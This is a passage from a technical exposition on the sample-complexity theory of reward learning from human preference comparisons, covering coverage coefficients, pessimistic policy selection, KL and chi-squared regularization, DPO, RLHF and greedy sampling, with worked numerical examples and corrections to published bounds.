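In the example, take v to be the features of y3, which are all zero. A policy that always answers y4 then has u = (0, 1, 0), which is the difference between y1 and y2. Nearly all the comparisons test this difference, so the coefficient is almost exactly 1 even though y4 never appears in the data. For a policy that always answers y1, or one that always answers y2, the coefficient is about sqrt(n), or 100 at n = 10,000. This growth cancels the 1/sqrt(n) decrease in the estimation error.

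Single-policy coverage means the coefficient is small for one target policy, usually the best one. All-policy coverage means it is small for every policy the learner might choose. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat this distinction as a key concept in offline reinforcement learning theory. The example has single-policy coverage of the best policy but not all-policy coverage.

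### The reference vector

Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so from the data we can at best estimate a policy's value relative to a reference, here the vector v. Subtracting v lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, theta · v, so it does not change their order, but it can make an infinite coverage coefficient finite.

In the earlier example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first parameter is unidentified, so the coefficient of the first response is infinite when v is zero. Setting v to the second response's features, (1, 0), changes u to (0, 1) and reduces the coefficient to 1.

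As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. This can fail when there are many prompts. Suppose one feature is the length of the prompt. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the rankings cannot identify its parameter. A policy's average feature vector contains the average prompt length, while v contains the length of a single prompt, so the coefficient is infinite unless the two lengths are equal. The average feature vector of a reference policy over the same prompts is a safer choice, because the prompt lengths then cancel.

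### Pessimism

The greedy policy ignores how uncertain each estimate is. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues takes this into account in three steps:

1. Fit theta_hat by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all the parameter vectors within a distance f of theta_hat in the Sigma-weighted norm, where f is the error bound for the estimate.
3. For each policy, find its lowest value relative to v over the confidence set, and choose the policy for which this is highest.

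The lowest value has a simple formula, apart from the bound on theta:

theta_hat · u - f × ||Sigma^(-1/2) u||.

This is the estimated value minus a penalty for poor coverage. In the four-response example with n = 10,000, a radius of f = 0.05 gives a set that contains the true theta about 98% of the time. After a misleading comparison, and with theta2 estimated correctly as 0.1, the algorithm computes the following values relative to y3:

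| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Coverage coefficient | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y1 | -0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | -3.54 |
| y2 | -1 | 1.36 | 100 | -3.64 |
| y3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The greedy policy picks y1 and the pessimistic policy picks y4.

Pessimism can also lead to a worse answer. At n = 1,000, the radius has to be about 0.16, which puts the lower bound for y4 below zero, so the pessimistic policy answers y3 and loses 0.1. When y3 wins its one comparison with y2, which happens 73% of the time, the greedy policy usually does better because it picks y4. The pessimistic policy gives up small gains like this to avoid a loss of 1.

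The proof that pessimism works is short. Write J for a policy's true value relative to v, L for its lower bound, pi* for the best policy and pi_hat for the chosen one. Then

suboptimality = [J(pi*) - L(pi*)] + [L(pi*) - L(pi_hat)] + [L(pi_hat) - J(pi_hat)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because pi_hat has the highest lower bound. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the true theta lies in the confidence set, since L is the lowest value over that set. Only J(pi*) - L(pi*) remains. The true theta and the parameters that give the lowest value both lie within f of theta_hat, so this bracket is at most 2f times the coverage coefficient of pi*. With probability at least 1 - delta,

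suboptimality ≤ C × sqrt((d + log(1/delta))/(gamma^2 n)) × ||Sigma^(-1/2) (E[phi(x, pi*(x))] - v)||.

The coverage of the chosen policy doesn't appear in the bound. A badly covered policy can be chosen only if its value is high even under the least favourable parameters, so its true value is also high.

The same argument works with any other policy in place of pi*. So even if the data do not cover the best policy, the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy they do cover. If v is the average feature vector of the policy that generated the compared responses, that policy's coefficient is zero, so with high probability the pessimistic policy is at least as good as that policy.

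When Sigma is singular, Zhu and colleagues use the same lambda correction as in the estimation bound. In any direction the comparisons don't cover, their choice of lambda makes the penalty proportional to B, so the algorithm uses roughly the lowest reward that the bound on theta allows.

The guarantee can require a lot of data. For 4,096 frozen features, the large-n formula gave about 117,000 comparisons for an error of 0.5 in the weighted norm. Guaranteeing a suboptimality of at most 0.1 when the coverage coefficient is 1 requires reducing that error to 0.05, which takes about 100 times as many comparisons, or about 12 million. Doubling the coefficient quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

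No other method can have a better worst-case rate. Zhu and colleagues prove for pairs that every method has a suboptimality of at least a constant times Lambda × sqrt(d/n) on some problem whose best policy has a coefficient of at most Lambda. They assume that d is above 6, Lambda is at least 2 and n is at least of order d Lambda^2.

The lower-bound construction uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. The response y1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than y2, independently for each prompt, and people compare each of them only with y3. Only a fraction 2/Lambda^2 of the comparisons involve y1, or about 6n/(d Lambda^2) per prompt. If the difference between y1 and y2 is smaller than about Lambda × sqrt(d/n), no method can reliably detect it, so every method picks the wrong response on a constant fraction of the prompts. The lower bound matches the upper bound in n, d and Lambda,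 but it uses a fixed reward range, so it does not show that the factor 1/gamma is necessary.

### When the greedy policy is safe

The greedy policy uses the same estimate as the pessimistic one, and it also works if the data cover every policy. Let u* and u_hat be the average feature vectors of the best and the greedy policy. The greedy policy has the highest estimated value, so theta_hat · (u* - u_hat) is at most zero, and therefore

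suboptimality = theta · (u* - u_hat) ≤ (theta - theta_hat) · (u* - u_hat) ≤ ||theta_hat - theta||_Sigma × ||Sigma^(-1/2) (u* - u_hat)||.

We do not know in advance which policy will be greedy, so the last factor has to be small for every policy. If the smallest eigenvalue of Sigma is s and the features have length at most L, this factor is at most 2L/sqrt(s). The suboptimality then shrinks like 1/sqrt(n) without pessimism. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about comparisons of single actions, where the greedy policy performs well if Sigma covers all directions well.

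The four-response example violates this condition because only one of the n comparisons tests theta1, a share that shrinks as n grows. It therefore also fails the eigenvalue condition for consistency. If 1% of the comparisons were between y2 and y3, there would be 100 of them at n = 10,000. The chance that y2 would win at least half of these is less than one in 100,000, and the greedy policy would almost never pick y1 or y2. The failure therefore comes from poor coverage, not from maximum likelihood. Poor coverage is a realistic concern for language models because some features of responses are so rare that even a large dataset contains only a few comparisons that test them.

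Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, for pairs, the greedy policy's suboptimality shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/sqrt(n) when the best response is clearly better than the others. This requires the first responses in the pairs to cover the best policy and the second responses to cover all possible responses. The bound is also proportional to the number of possible responses, so it is useful for choosing from a short list but not for free text.

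### Rewards that are not linear

Zhan and colleagues also extend pessimism to general reward functions, again for pairs. They start with a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, such as the functions a given neural network can represent. Their confidence set contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum. For each policy, they find the candidate in this set that gives it the smallest advantage over a reference policy, then choose the policy whose smallest advantage is largest. The reference policy serves the same purpose as the vector v.

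Their coverage coefficient no longer needs Sigma. For each candidate reward, take the amount by which it underestimates the target policy's advantage over the reference policy, and divide it by the candidate's root mean square error on the compared pairs. The coefficient is the largest such ratio in the class, or zero if no ratio is positive. It is large if some candidate predicts the comparisons well but badly underestimates the target policy. Apart from constants, the suboptimality is at most

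coefficient × (1/gamma) × sqrt(log(N/delta)/n),

where N measures the size of the class and gamma is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward differences. For linear rewards the coefficient is never larger than the one based on Sigma, so the theorem recovers the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

The coefficient depends heavily on how flexible the class is. If the reference policy is the one that generated the second response in each pair, the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest density ratio, which is the probability of a response under the target policy divided by its probability in the data. The coefficient can reach this bound if the class contains all possible functions. Suppose the target policy always gives a certain 200-token response, and the policy that generated the data chooses each of those tokens with probability 0.7.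 The probability of the whole response in the data is then 0.7^200, or about 10^-31, so the coefficient can exceed 10^15. A useful guarantee for text therefore has to assume that the reward function assigns similar rewards to similar responses.

### Comparing whole trajectories

A robot or an assistant in a long conversation makes a series of H choices, called a trajectory, and people often compare whole trajectories. The reward of a trajectory is usually the sum of the rewards of its steps. Zhu and colleagues handle linear rewards here by adding up the features over the steps. But the range of possible total rewards grows with H, and the factor 1/gamma grows exponentially with that range.

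Coverage can refer to individual steps or to whole trajectories, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always picks the first. At each step, the target policy is twice as likely as the data policy to take the first action, but it is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole trajectory. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to argue that trajectory coverage is too strong a requirement. If every action leads back to the same state and the data record a reward at every step, a moderately large dataset is enough to estimate the value of each action.

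Zhan and colleagues prove that it can fail when people only compare pairs of whole trajectories. In an example equivalent to theirs, each response has two sentences, and every response in the data cites a source in exactly one of them. The reward is either 1 for each sentence with a source and 0 for each sentence without one, or the reverse. Every response in the data earns a total of 1 in both cases, so either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, and the comparisons give no information about which reward is correct.

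The best response cites sources in both sentences in one case and in neither sentence in the other, and it earns 2 in each case. A method's losses in the two cases add up to 2 whatever it chooses, so it loses at least 1 in one of them. If each sentence cites a source half the time, the best policy's per-step density ratio is only 2, but its trajectory ratio is infinite because the best response never appears in the data.

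*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this lower bound as showing that trajectory coverage is essential.

In June 2026, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved for pairs that per-step coverage of the best policy alone can be enough. Their bound on the suboptimality is of order H^2 × sqrt(C/n), where C is the largest per-step density ratio, times constants that depend on the comparison model and the range of total rewards. They make these assumptions instead:

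- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and the class of candidate rewards contains the true one.
- Both trajectories in a pair come independently from the same policy, and that policy is Markov, meaning that each choice depends only on the current state and not on how the policy got there.
- The functions used to predict future reward are rich enough that calculating one step backwards from any of them gives another function in the class, at least approximately.

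The citation example violates the Markov assumption. To cite exactly one source, the policy must know when writing the second sentence whether the first cited any, and the state does not record this. A Markov policy would choose independently for each sentence, so a quarter of the responses would cite a source in both sentences and another quarter in neither. Comparisons between these two kinds of response would quickly show which is better.

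The proof rests on an inequality that *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) introduced and later work sharpened. For any function g of a state and an action,

(expected total of g under the target policy)^2 ≤ H × C × (mean squared total of g under the data policy).

If g is the error in the step reward, a small error in the total rewards of the observed trajectories implies a small error in the value of the target policy. In the citation example, the error could be +1 for each sentence with a source and -1 for each sentence without one. These errors sum to 0 for every response in the data, but to 2 for a response that cites two sources. The inequality fails there because the data policy is not Markov.

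Ren and Xie's theorem gives a real improvement only when different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot arm reaches one position by several routes. For language models that write one token at a time, the state normally includes the prompt and all the tokens so far, so different histories lead to different states. This makes every policy Markov, but the last state and action together are the entire response, so per-step coverage at the last token is the same as trajectory coverage.

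The additive reward also matters. Ren and Xie study tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, as in a mathematical proof, using data that record only whether each trajectory succeeded. Even with a per-step density ratio of at most 2, the number of trajectories any method needs can grow like 2^H. At H = 20, an expected suboptimality below 1/8 can require more than 260,000 trajectories. Using comparisons instead would not reduce this number, because anyone with the success records could simulate the comparisons.

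### Which results cover longer rankings

| Result | Proved for |
| --- | --- |
| Pessimistic policy, linear rewards (Zhu and colleagues) | Rankings, with either estimator |
| Failure of the greedy policy (Zhu and colleagues) | Pairs |
| Lower bound of order Lambda × sqrt(d/n) (Zhu and colleagues) | Pairs |
| Pessimistic policy, general rewards (Zhan and colleagues) | Pairs |
| Per-step coverage can fail (Zhan and colleagues) | Pairs |
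| Per-step coverage can suffice (Ren and Xie) | Pairs |

The three-bracket proof needs only a confidence set that contains the true theta, so it works for rankings of any length. For the full-ranking estimator, the published suboptimality bound has an unnecessary factor of K^4 that comes from the estimator's error bound. A tighter error bound removes this factor.

The argument for general rewards extends to rankings because the true reward stays in the confidence set with high probability whatever kind of outcome people report. A candidate reward that predicts whole rankings well must also predict the pairs within them well. The negative results cover only pairs, which are rankings with K = 2, so the lower bound does not show how the best possible rate changes as K grows.

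### Coverage and pessimism for a neural reward model

If developers freeze the network and train only its last layer, they can measure coverage before collecting any labels. They compute Sigma from the features of the responses they plan to compare, sample responses from a policy, average their features and solve one linear system. With 4,096 features, Sigma has about 17 million entries, few enough for this to be practical. They can do this for any policy they already have, but the theorem's coefficient depends on the best policy, which they do not know, so they have to assume its value.

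Pessimism is also feasible with frozen features, though the penalty applies to the average features over all prompts rather than to each response separately. A simpler method subtracts f × ||Sigma^(-1/2) (phi(x, y) - v)|| from each response's score and then trains the policy as usual. The result is still a valid lower bound, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts, each with its own feature, and the comparisons test these features equally often. If the target policy's response to each prompt differs from the reference by one unit of that prompt's feature, the penalty is 10f per response but only f for the policy as a whole. Developers have to tune f in both versions, since the theorem leaves its constant unspecified.

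When developers train the whole network, neither calculation is practical. A covariance matrix for 6 billion parameters would have 3.6 × 10^19 entries, and the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues requires a search over every reward function the network can represent. They acknowledge that choosing a policy by their method is computationally hard in general, and propose a version that trains the reward model and the policy against each other. The reward model learns to fit the comparisons while giving the policy's current responses low scores relative to those of a reference policy, and the policy learns to raise its score. The reward model can lower a response's relative score without fitting the comparisons worse only when the comparisons leave that score uncertain, so the policy learns to avoid such responses. Zhan and colleagues show how to compute the gradients but do not prove that this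 training finds the policy in their theorem.

The theory is still far from covering such models. Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that sharp and complete results on reinforcement learning exist only in relatively basic settings, and their book concentrates on problems with finitely many states and actions. Zhu and colleagues suggest several heuristics for neural networks. One is the penalty OpenAI used to keep the policy close to its starting point, which they regard as a practical form of pessimism.

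## Coverage when the policy stays close to a reference model

The coverage guarantees so far concern only a policy's expected true reward, but developers of language models usually train a policy to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty limits how much more often the trained policy can give any response than the reference model does. Comparisons of responses from the reference model therefore carry some information about every policy that training can produce, but the amount falls exponentially as the penalty weakens.

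### The objective and its optimum

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt x it is

KL(pi || pi_ref) = sum over y of pi(y | x) × log(pi(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x)),

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always gives one response, which the reference gives with probability p, has a KL divergence of log(1/p). With beta for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

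J_beta(pi) = E[r(x, y)] - beta × E[KL(pi || pi_ref)].

To derive the optimum stated earlier, take one prompt and let Z be the sum of pi_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/beta) over all responses, and let

pi*(y | x) = pi_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/beta)/Z.

Then r(x, y) equals beta × log(pi*(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x)) + beta × log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

J_beta(pi) = beta × log Z - beta × KL(pi || pi*).

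Only the last term depends on pi, and it is zero exactly when pi = pi*. So pi* is the optimum, and any other policy falls short of it by beta × KL(pi || pi*).

### Finite coverage, but often poor

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r/beta) lies between 1 and exp(R/beta), and so does Z, which is an average of exp(r/beta). The optimal policy is therefore at most exp(R/beta) times as likely as the reference to give any response. For R = 4, this limit is about 55 at beta = 1, 3,000 at beta = 0.5 and 2 × 10^17 at beta = 0.1. The same limit holds for a policy trained on an estimated reward if the estimates also lie between 0 and R.

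The ratio also cannot exceed 1/pi_ref(y | x), since no probability exceeds 1. Suppose the best response has reward 4, the reference gives it once in 1,000 times, and every other response has reward 0:

| beta | Limit exp(4/beta) | Actual ratio for the best response | Its probability under pi* | True reward lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.7% | 3.97 |
| 1 | 55 | 52 | 5.2% | 3.79 |
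| 0.5 | 3,000 | 749 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.0005 |

At beta = 1, coverage is good mainly because the optimal policy rarely gives the best response. A policy can be optimal under the penalised measure and still miss most of the available reward.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

Let e(x, y) be the estimated reward minus the true one, and let pi_hat be the optimum for the estimated reward. Its loss in the penalised objective is exactly beta × KL(pi_hat || pi*). When the errors are small, the KL divergence between two policies of this form is about half the variance of e/beta, so

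loss ≈ Var(e)/(2 beta),

where the variance is over responses drawn from pi*.

If responses a and b have rewards log 2 and 0, beta = 1, and the reference model picks each half the time, the optimal policy picks a with probability 2/3. If the estimated reward difference is too large by 0.1, the learned policy picks a 69% of the time and loses 0.0011 in the KL-regularized objective. If it is too large by 0.2, the loss is 0.0042, about four times as much.

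Without the penalty, the policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward. An error of 0.1 can then reverse the order of two responses whose true rewards differ by almost 0.1, and the loss is the whole difference. With the penalty, the objective is smooth at its maximum, so small errors have no first-order effect. The penalised loss therefore scales with the squared reward error, which shrinks like 1/n with n comparisons. Reaching a loss of epsilon takes on the order of 1/epsilon comparisons instead of 1/epsilon^2.

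Part of this gain comes from changing the target from the best response to pi*. If the reference gives the best response with probability p, the expected reward of pi* can fall short of the best by up to beta × log(1/p). Getting the true reward within epsilon of the best therefore requires, in the worst case, a beta of about epsilon/log(1/p). Because the loss bound contains a factor 1/beta, this choice of beta brings the required sample size back to order 1/epsilon^2.

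Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the change between the two rates. They assume S prompts with A responses each, a separate reward for every response, and data from the reference policy. Let C be the largest ratio pi*(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x). Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case loss in the penalised objective is

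the smaller of SAC/(beta n) and sqrt(SAC/n).

The fast rate applies once beta exceeds sqrt(SAC/n). With SAC = 400 and n = 40,000, that threshold is 0.1. At beta = 1 the rate is 0.01, and for any beta below 0.1 it is 0.1, the same as with no penalty. The proof covers rewards that the learner observes directly with noise, not preferences, and the factor SA makes the result useless for free text, where A is enormous.

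### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that with this objective the estimated reward can be used without correcting for its uncertainty. Their offline method, which they call greedy because it omits this correction, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the policy proportional to pi_ref(y | x) exp(r_hat(x, y)/beta). Unlike the greedy policy in the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, this policy gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

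The theorems cover fixed data and data collected during learning, under two models of preference. One is Bradley-Terry, with rewards between 0 and 1. The other is a general preference model in which each pair of responses has its own win probability and no rewards need exist, so a can usually beat b, b can usually beat c, and c can usually beat a. Under the general model, the target is the equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each maximizes its probability of producing the preferred response minus a KL penalty. All the theorems concern pairwise comparisons of single responses to a prompt, not long interactions.

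Their coverage coefficient concerns a pair of policies. If mu1 and mu2 are the distributions of the first and second response in the data, it is

C = max over x, y1, y2 of [pi1(y1 | x) pi2(y2 | x)]/[mu1(y1 | x) mu2(y2 | x)].

The theorems use it with both pi1 and pi2 equal to the reference, so C = 1 if developers draw both responses from the reference. (The printed definition uses the frequencies in the dataset itself, which would make C infinite whenever the reference can produce a response that the dataset happens to lack. The proof needs only the distributions that generated the data.)

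For Bradley-Terry preferences, with N candidate reward functions of which one is true, the offline theorem states that with probability at least 1 - delta the penalised loss is at most epsilon once

n ≥ 6 × (1/beta) × exp(2/beta + 1) × C × log(N/delta)/epsilon.

The proof has four steps:

1. The loss is at most 1/beta times the mean squared reward error under some policy between pi_hat and pi*. This is the quadratic property, now as a strict inequality.
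2. Any constant per prompt can be subtracted from the error. Subtracting its average over reference responses leaves, at most, the squared error in the reward difference between one response from the intermediate policy and one from the reference.
3. The intermediate policy is at most exp(1/beta) times as likely as the reference to give any response, so replacing it with the reference multiplies the bound by at most that factor. Going from the reference to the data adds the factor C.
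4. The maximum likelihood estimate has a squared error of order log(N/delta)/n on the data.

The constants need two corrections. In step 3 the paper uses exp(2/beta), although only one of the two responses changes its distribution, so exp(1/beta) is enough. Ji and colleagues quote the result with the smaller factor. In step 4 the proof converts errors in probability to errors in reward by multiplying the squares by 2e, where it should use (2e)^2. The maximum likelihood bound for general reward classes, 2 log(N/delta)/(gamma^2 n), supplies a valid replacement. With gamma = 0.197 for rewards between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

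n ≥ 52 × (1/beta) × exp(1/beta) × C × log(N/delta)/epsilon.

The numbers that multiply C × log(N/delta)/epsilon are then:

| beta | Bradley-Terry, as printed | Bradley-Terry, corrected | General preferences, as printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 121 | 141 | 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 760 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 1.8 million | 38,000 | 9 × 10^20 |

For a reward range R, the corrected factor is 2 exp(R/beta)/(gamma^2 beta), where gamma = 1/(2 + exp(R) + exp(-R)). Two terms grow exponentially with R: exp(R/beta), which measures how far the policy can move from the data, and 1/gamma^2, which reflects how a wide reward range weakens the guarantee, as in the error bounds for the reward. Going from R = 1 to R = 4 at beta = 1 raises the factor from 141 to about 350,000. Jiang and Xie warn against calling such quantities constants and reporting only the dependence on epsilon, and the last column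 of the table illustrates why.

Pessimism is unnecessary here because a response that is rare under the reference stays fairly rare under every policy the method could return. With a fixed beta and enough data from the reference, one unlucky comparison cannot distort the policy as it did in the four-response example. Wu and colleagues describe their requirement as single-policy coverage, but the single policy is the reference. Data that cover the reference also cover every other candidate policy within a factor of exp(R/beta), so the requirement in effect gives all-policy coverage, though the factor grows exponentially with R/beta.

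In the online version, each round draws a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference. A person compares them, and the learner refits the reward. After T rounds, the total penalised regret is at most of order

(1/beta) × exp(2/beta) × d_E × log(NT/delta).

The proof gives this form, but the theorem as printed has a single exp(1/beta). Here d_E is the eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often a new pair can still separate candidate rewards that agree on all earlier pairs. Regret thus grows like log T instead of the usual sqrt(T), without optimism (a bonus for responses whose rewards are uncertain). The reference policy's randomness already keeps the learner trying every response. In simulations with six responses and beta = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

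In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) replace the eluder dimension in this bound with log T. Any two candidate policies are within a factor exp(2/beta) of each other, so data from every earlier round help to limit the current error. They also prove that an optimistic method has regret of order the smaller of d_E/beta and sqrt(d_E T), up to logarithms and without the exponential factor. Greedy sampling has the better bound roughly when exp(2/beta) × log T is below d_E. For a million rounds and d_E = 1,000, that means beta above about 0.47.

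Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulation with three prompts, three responses and directly observed rewards. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic method under strong and moderate penalties, but the optimistic method did better once the penalty was weak enough.

None of these greedy bounds shows that responses from the current policy make better training data than responses from the reference. The offline bound for reference data has the smaller exponential.

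### Fixed data or samples from the current policy

Whether the KL penalty really protects a policy also depends on how training applies it. With the implied reward of direct preference optimization (DPO) derived earlier, the Bradley-Terry loss for a preferred response y1 and a rejected one y2 is

-log sigmoid(beta × log(pi(y1 | x)/pi_ref(y1 | x)) - beta × log(pi(y2 | x)/pi_ref(y2 | x))).

This formula uses only responses in the dataset. Standard RLHF instead samples new responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and calculates the penalty on them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this online, although it involves no new human labels.

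The comparison of the two methods uses two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires pi(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x) to be bounded for every policy pi, which means pi_ref must give every possible response at least some minimum probability. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of pi_ref.

DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose the reference model generates only y1 and y2, never y3. DPO fits the rewards of y1 and y2 almost perfectly, but underestimates both by 0.01. With beta = 0.1, their probabilities are then too low by a factor of exp(-0.1), and the missing 9.5% can go to y3. In that case the KL divergence is infinite and J_beta is minus infinity. Real language models assign every text some positive probability, so their divergence would be finite. If the reference gave y3 a probability of 10^-31, the KL penalty would be about 0.66. Still, the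 example shows that a good fit on the data does not keep DPO near the reference elsewhere.

Song and colleagues prove that, under global coverage, DPO's loss is at most of order C × sqrt(mean squared reward error). For standard RLHF, they prove the same kind of bound with the local coefficient, which is never larger than the global one. The proof requires the reward model's scores to lie between -R' and R', which keeps the policy within a KL divergence of 2R'/beta from the reference model.

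RLHF's guarantee depends largely on this bound on the scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give y3 an unlimited score, and that DPO would get the same guarantee if one first removed all policies too far from the reference. They treat the methods differently because, they argue, developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, while DPO's implied reward has no natural limit.

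Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and calculates the penalty on fresh samples from the current policy. On the TL;DR summarisation dataset, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. This fits the theory, though a divergence of 49 still allows enormous probability ratios. The local coefficient can be exponential in the KL divergence, and Song and colleagues conjectured that the KL penalty is too weak to give a guarantee based on coverage of the best policy alone.

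### The case for a stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence measures the wrong thing. They judge policies by true reward, without subtracting a penalty. Let the average density ratio of a policy be

C(pi) = E[pi(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from pi.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under pi is at most sqrt(C(pi)) times the root mean square error under the reference. So when C(pi) is small, a reward model that fits the data accurately is also accurate on average under the policy. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can be much smaller than C(pi). For a policy that always gives the 200-token response with reference probability 10^-31, the KL divergence is about 71 but C(pi) is about 10^31. At beta = 0.01, the KL penalty is only 0.7, so a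 modest overestimate of the reward can outweigh it.

They therefore penalise beta × C(pi), which is the chi-squared divergence up to scale and a constant. If s is the root mean square error in reward differences on the data, then

sqrt(C(pi)) × s ≤ beta × C(pi) + s^2/(4 beta).

The penalty thus covers the possible error of any policy, apart from a small amount that is the same for all of them, and maximising the penalised estimate becomes a form of pessimism. Against any comparison policy pi, the loss in true reward is at most of order

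sqrt(C(pi)) × s + beta × C(pi) + s^2/beta.

With the best beta, the bound is of order sqrt(C(pi)) × s, which shrinks like 1/sqrt(n) and depends on the coverage of the comparison policy only. The theorem is proved for pairs. It has no factor of the form exp(R/beta), but it still has a factor exponential in the reward range, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The best beta depends on C(pi), which developers do not know. If they choose beta without it, the bound has C(pi) in place of sqrt(C(pi)).

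The practical algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces beta × log(ratio) with beta × (ratio + log(ratio)), where ratio is pi(y | x)/pi_ref(y | x), and clips extreme values. With unlimited data, the resulting policy is at most 1 + R/beta times as likely as the reference to give any particular response. For R = 4 and beta = 0.5, this bound is 9, compared with about 3,000 under the KL penalty.

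Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| y2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| y3 | the rest | 0 | 0 |

With probability about 14%, none of n comparisons includes y1 or y2. The data then fit both reward functions equally well, and the estimator may return the mistaken one. No method can find y1 in that case, but a good one should still do about as well as always answering y0. For n = 10,000, the losses relative to y0 are:

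| beta | KL penalty | Chi-squared and KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

With a weak KL penalty, the policy mostly answers y2, and with a strong one it gives y3 too often. A beta near 1/log(n), about 0.11, limits the loss to about 1/sqrt(n), so Huang and colleagues go too far when they say that no beta gives the KL penalty a good trade-off in this example. They give a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every beta. The simple example does show that the safe range is narrow, and a developer would have to find it without knowing the true rewards.

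DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses along with the rejected ones, which is not in itself a sign of failure. In the example, the shift is harmful. At beta = 0.05 the KL policy gives both y0 and y3 less often than the reference does, although they are the only responses in the data, and the probability goes to the worthless y2. Song and colleagues describe a case with linear features in which the same shift is correct, because the best response is missing from the data and the model extrapolates to it.

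### What the later results settle

The greedy sampling theorem is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result because it concerns a different objective and a fixed beta. In their example at beta = 0.05, the factor exp(1/beta) is 485 million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for 10,000 comparisons. A simple method achieves the 1/epsilon rate for someone who regards the KL penalty as part of the goal, for instance because the reference model has valuable qualities that the reward model does not measure. But anyone who uses the penalty only to guard against reward errors has to weaken it as data accumulate, and then the exponential factor matters.

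Pessimism can reduce that factor even when the KL penalty is part of the goal. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a pessimistic method needs on the order of 1/epsilon samples when the data cover only the optimal policy, and that every method needs a number that grows with that policy's largest density ratio. This ratio can be far below the general limit of exp(R/beta). In the example with the once-in-1,000 response, the ratio was 1,000 at beta = 0.25, while the limit was 8.9 million. At beta = 1, the ratio was 52 and the limit was 55, so pessimism can reduce the factor only slightly. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also obtains the 1/epsilon rate when the usual order of the two policies in the KL divergence is reversed.

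### From pairs to longer rankings

Much of this theory also holds for rankings because it does not depend on the kind of feedback. The optimum, the limit exp(R/beta) and the quadratic loss are properties of the objective. The bounds of Song and colleagues take the reward error as given, so they apply however the developer estimated the reward.

The offline greedy theorem for Bradley-Terry preferences extends to Plackett-Luce rankings. Only step 4 of its proof uses the comparisons, and the maximum likelihood bound in that step holds for whole rankings too. If developers draw all K responses independently from the reference model, n rankings give a guarantee at least as strong as n pairs do, but the guarantee proved this way does not improve as K grows. The ranking bound can also replace the pairwise bound for the chi-squared penalty with a separately fitted reward model. DPO and χPO can use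 the Plackett-Luce likelihood because the per-prompt constant in their implied rewards cancels.

The online theorems of Wu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues apply to pairs in which one response always comes from the reference model. Extending them to rankings of K responses requires a rule for choosing the other K - 2 responses and a new analysis of how much information each ranking provides. The general preference model is harder to extend, because win probabilities for pairs do not determine the probabilities of longer rankings.

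## Learning when the comparisons can be chosen

The offline guarantees assume that the data already cover the best policy, or every policy the learner might return. Developers who can choose what people compare don't need that assumption, because an algorithm can create the coverage by always picking the responses whose reward difference it can predict least accurately.

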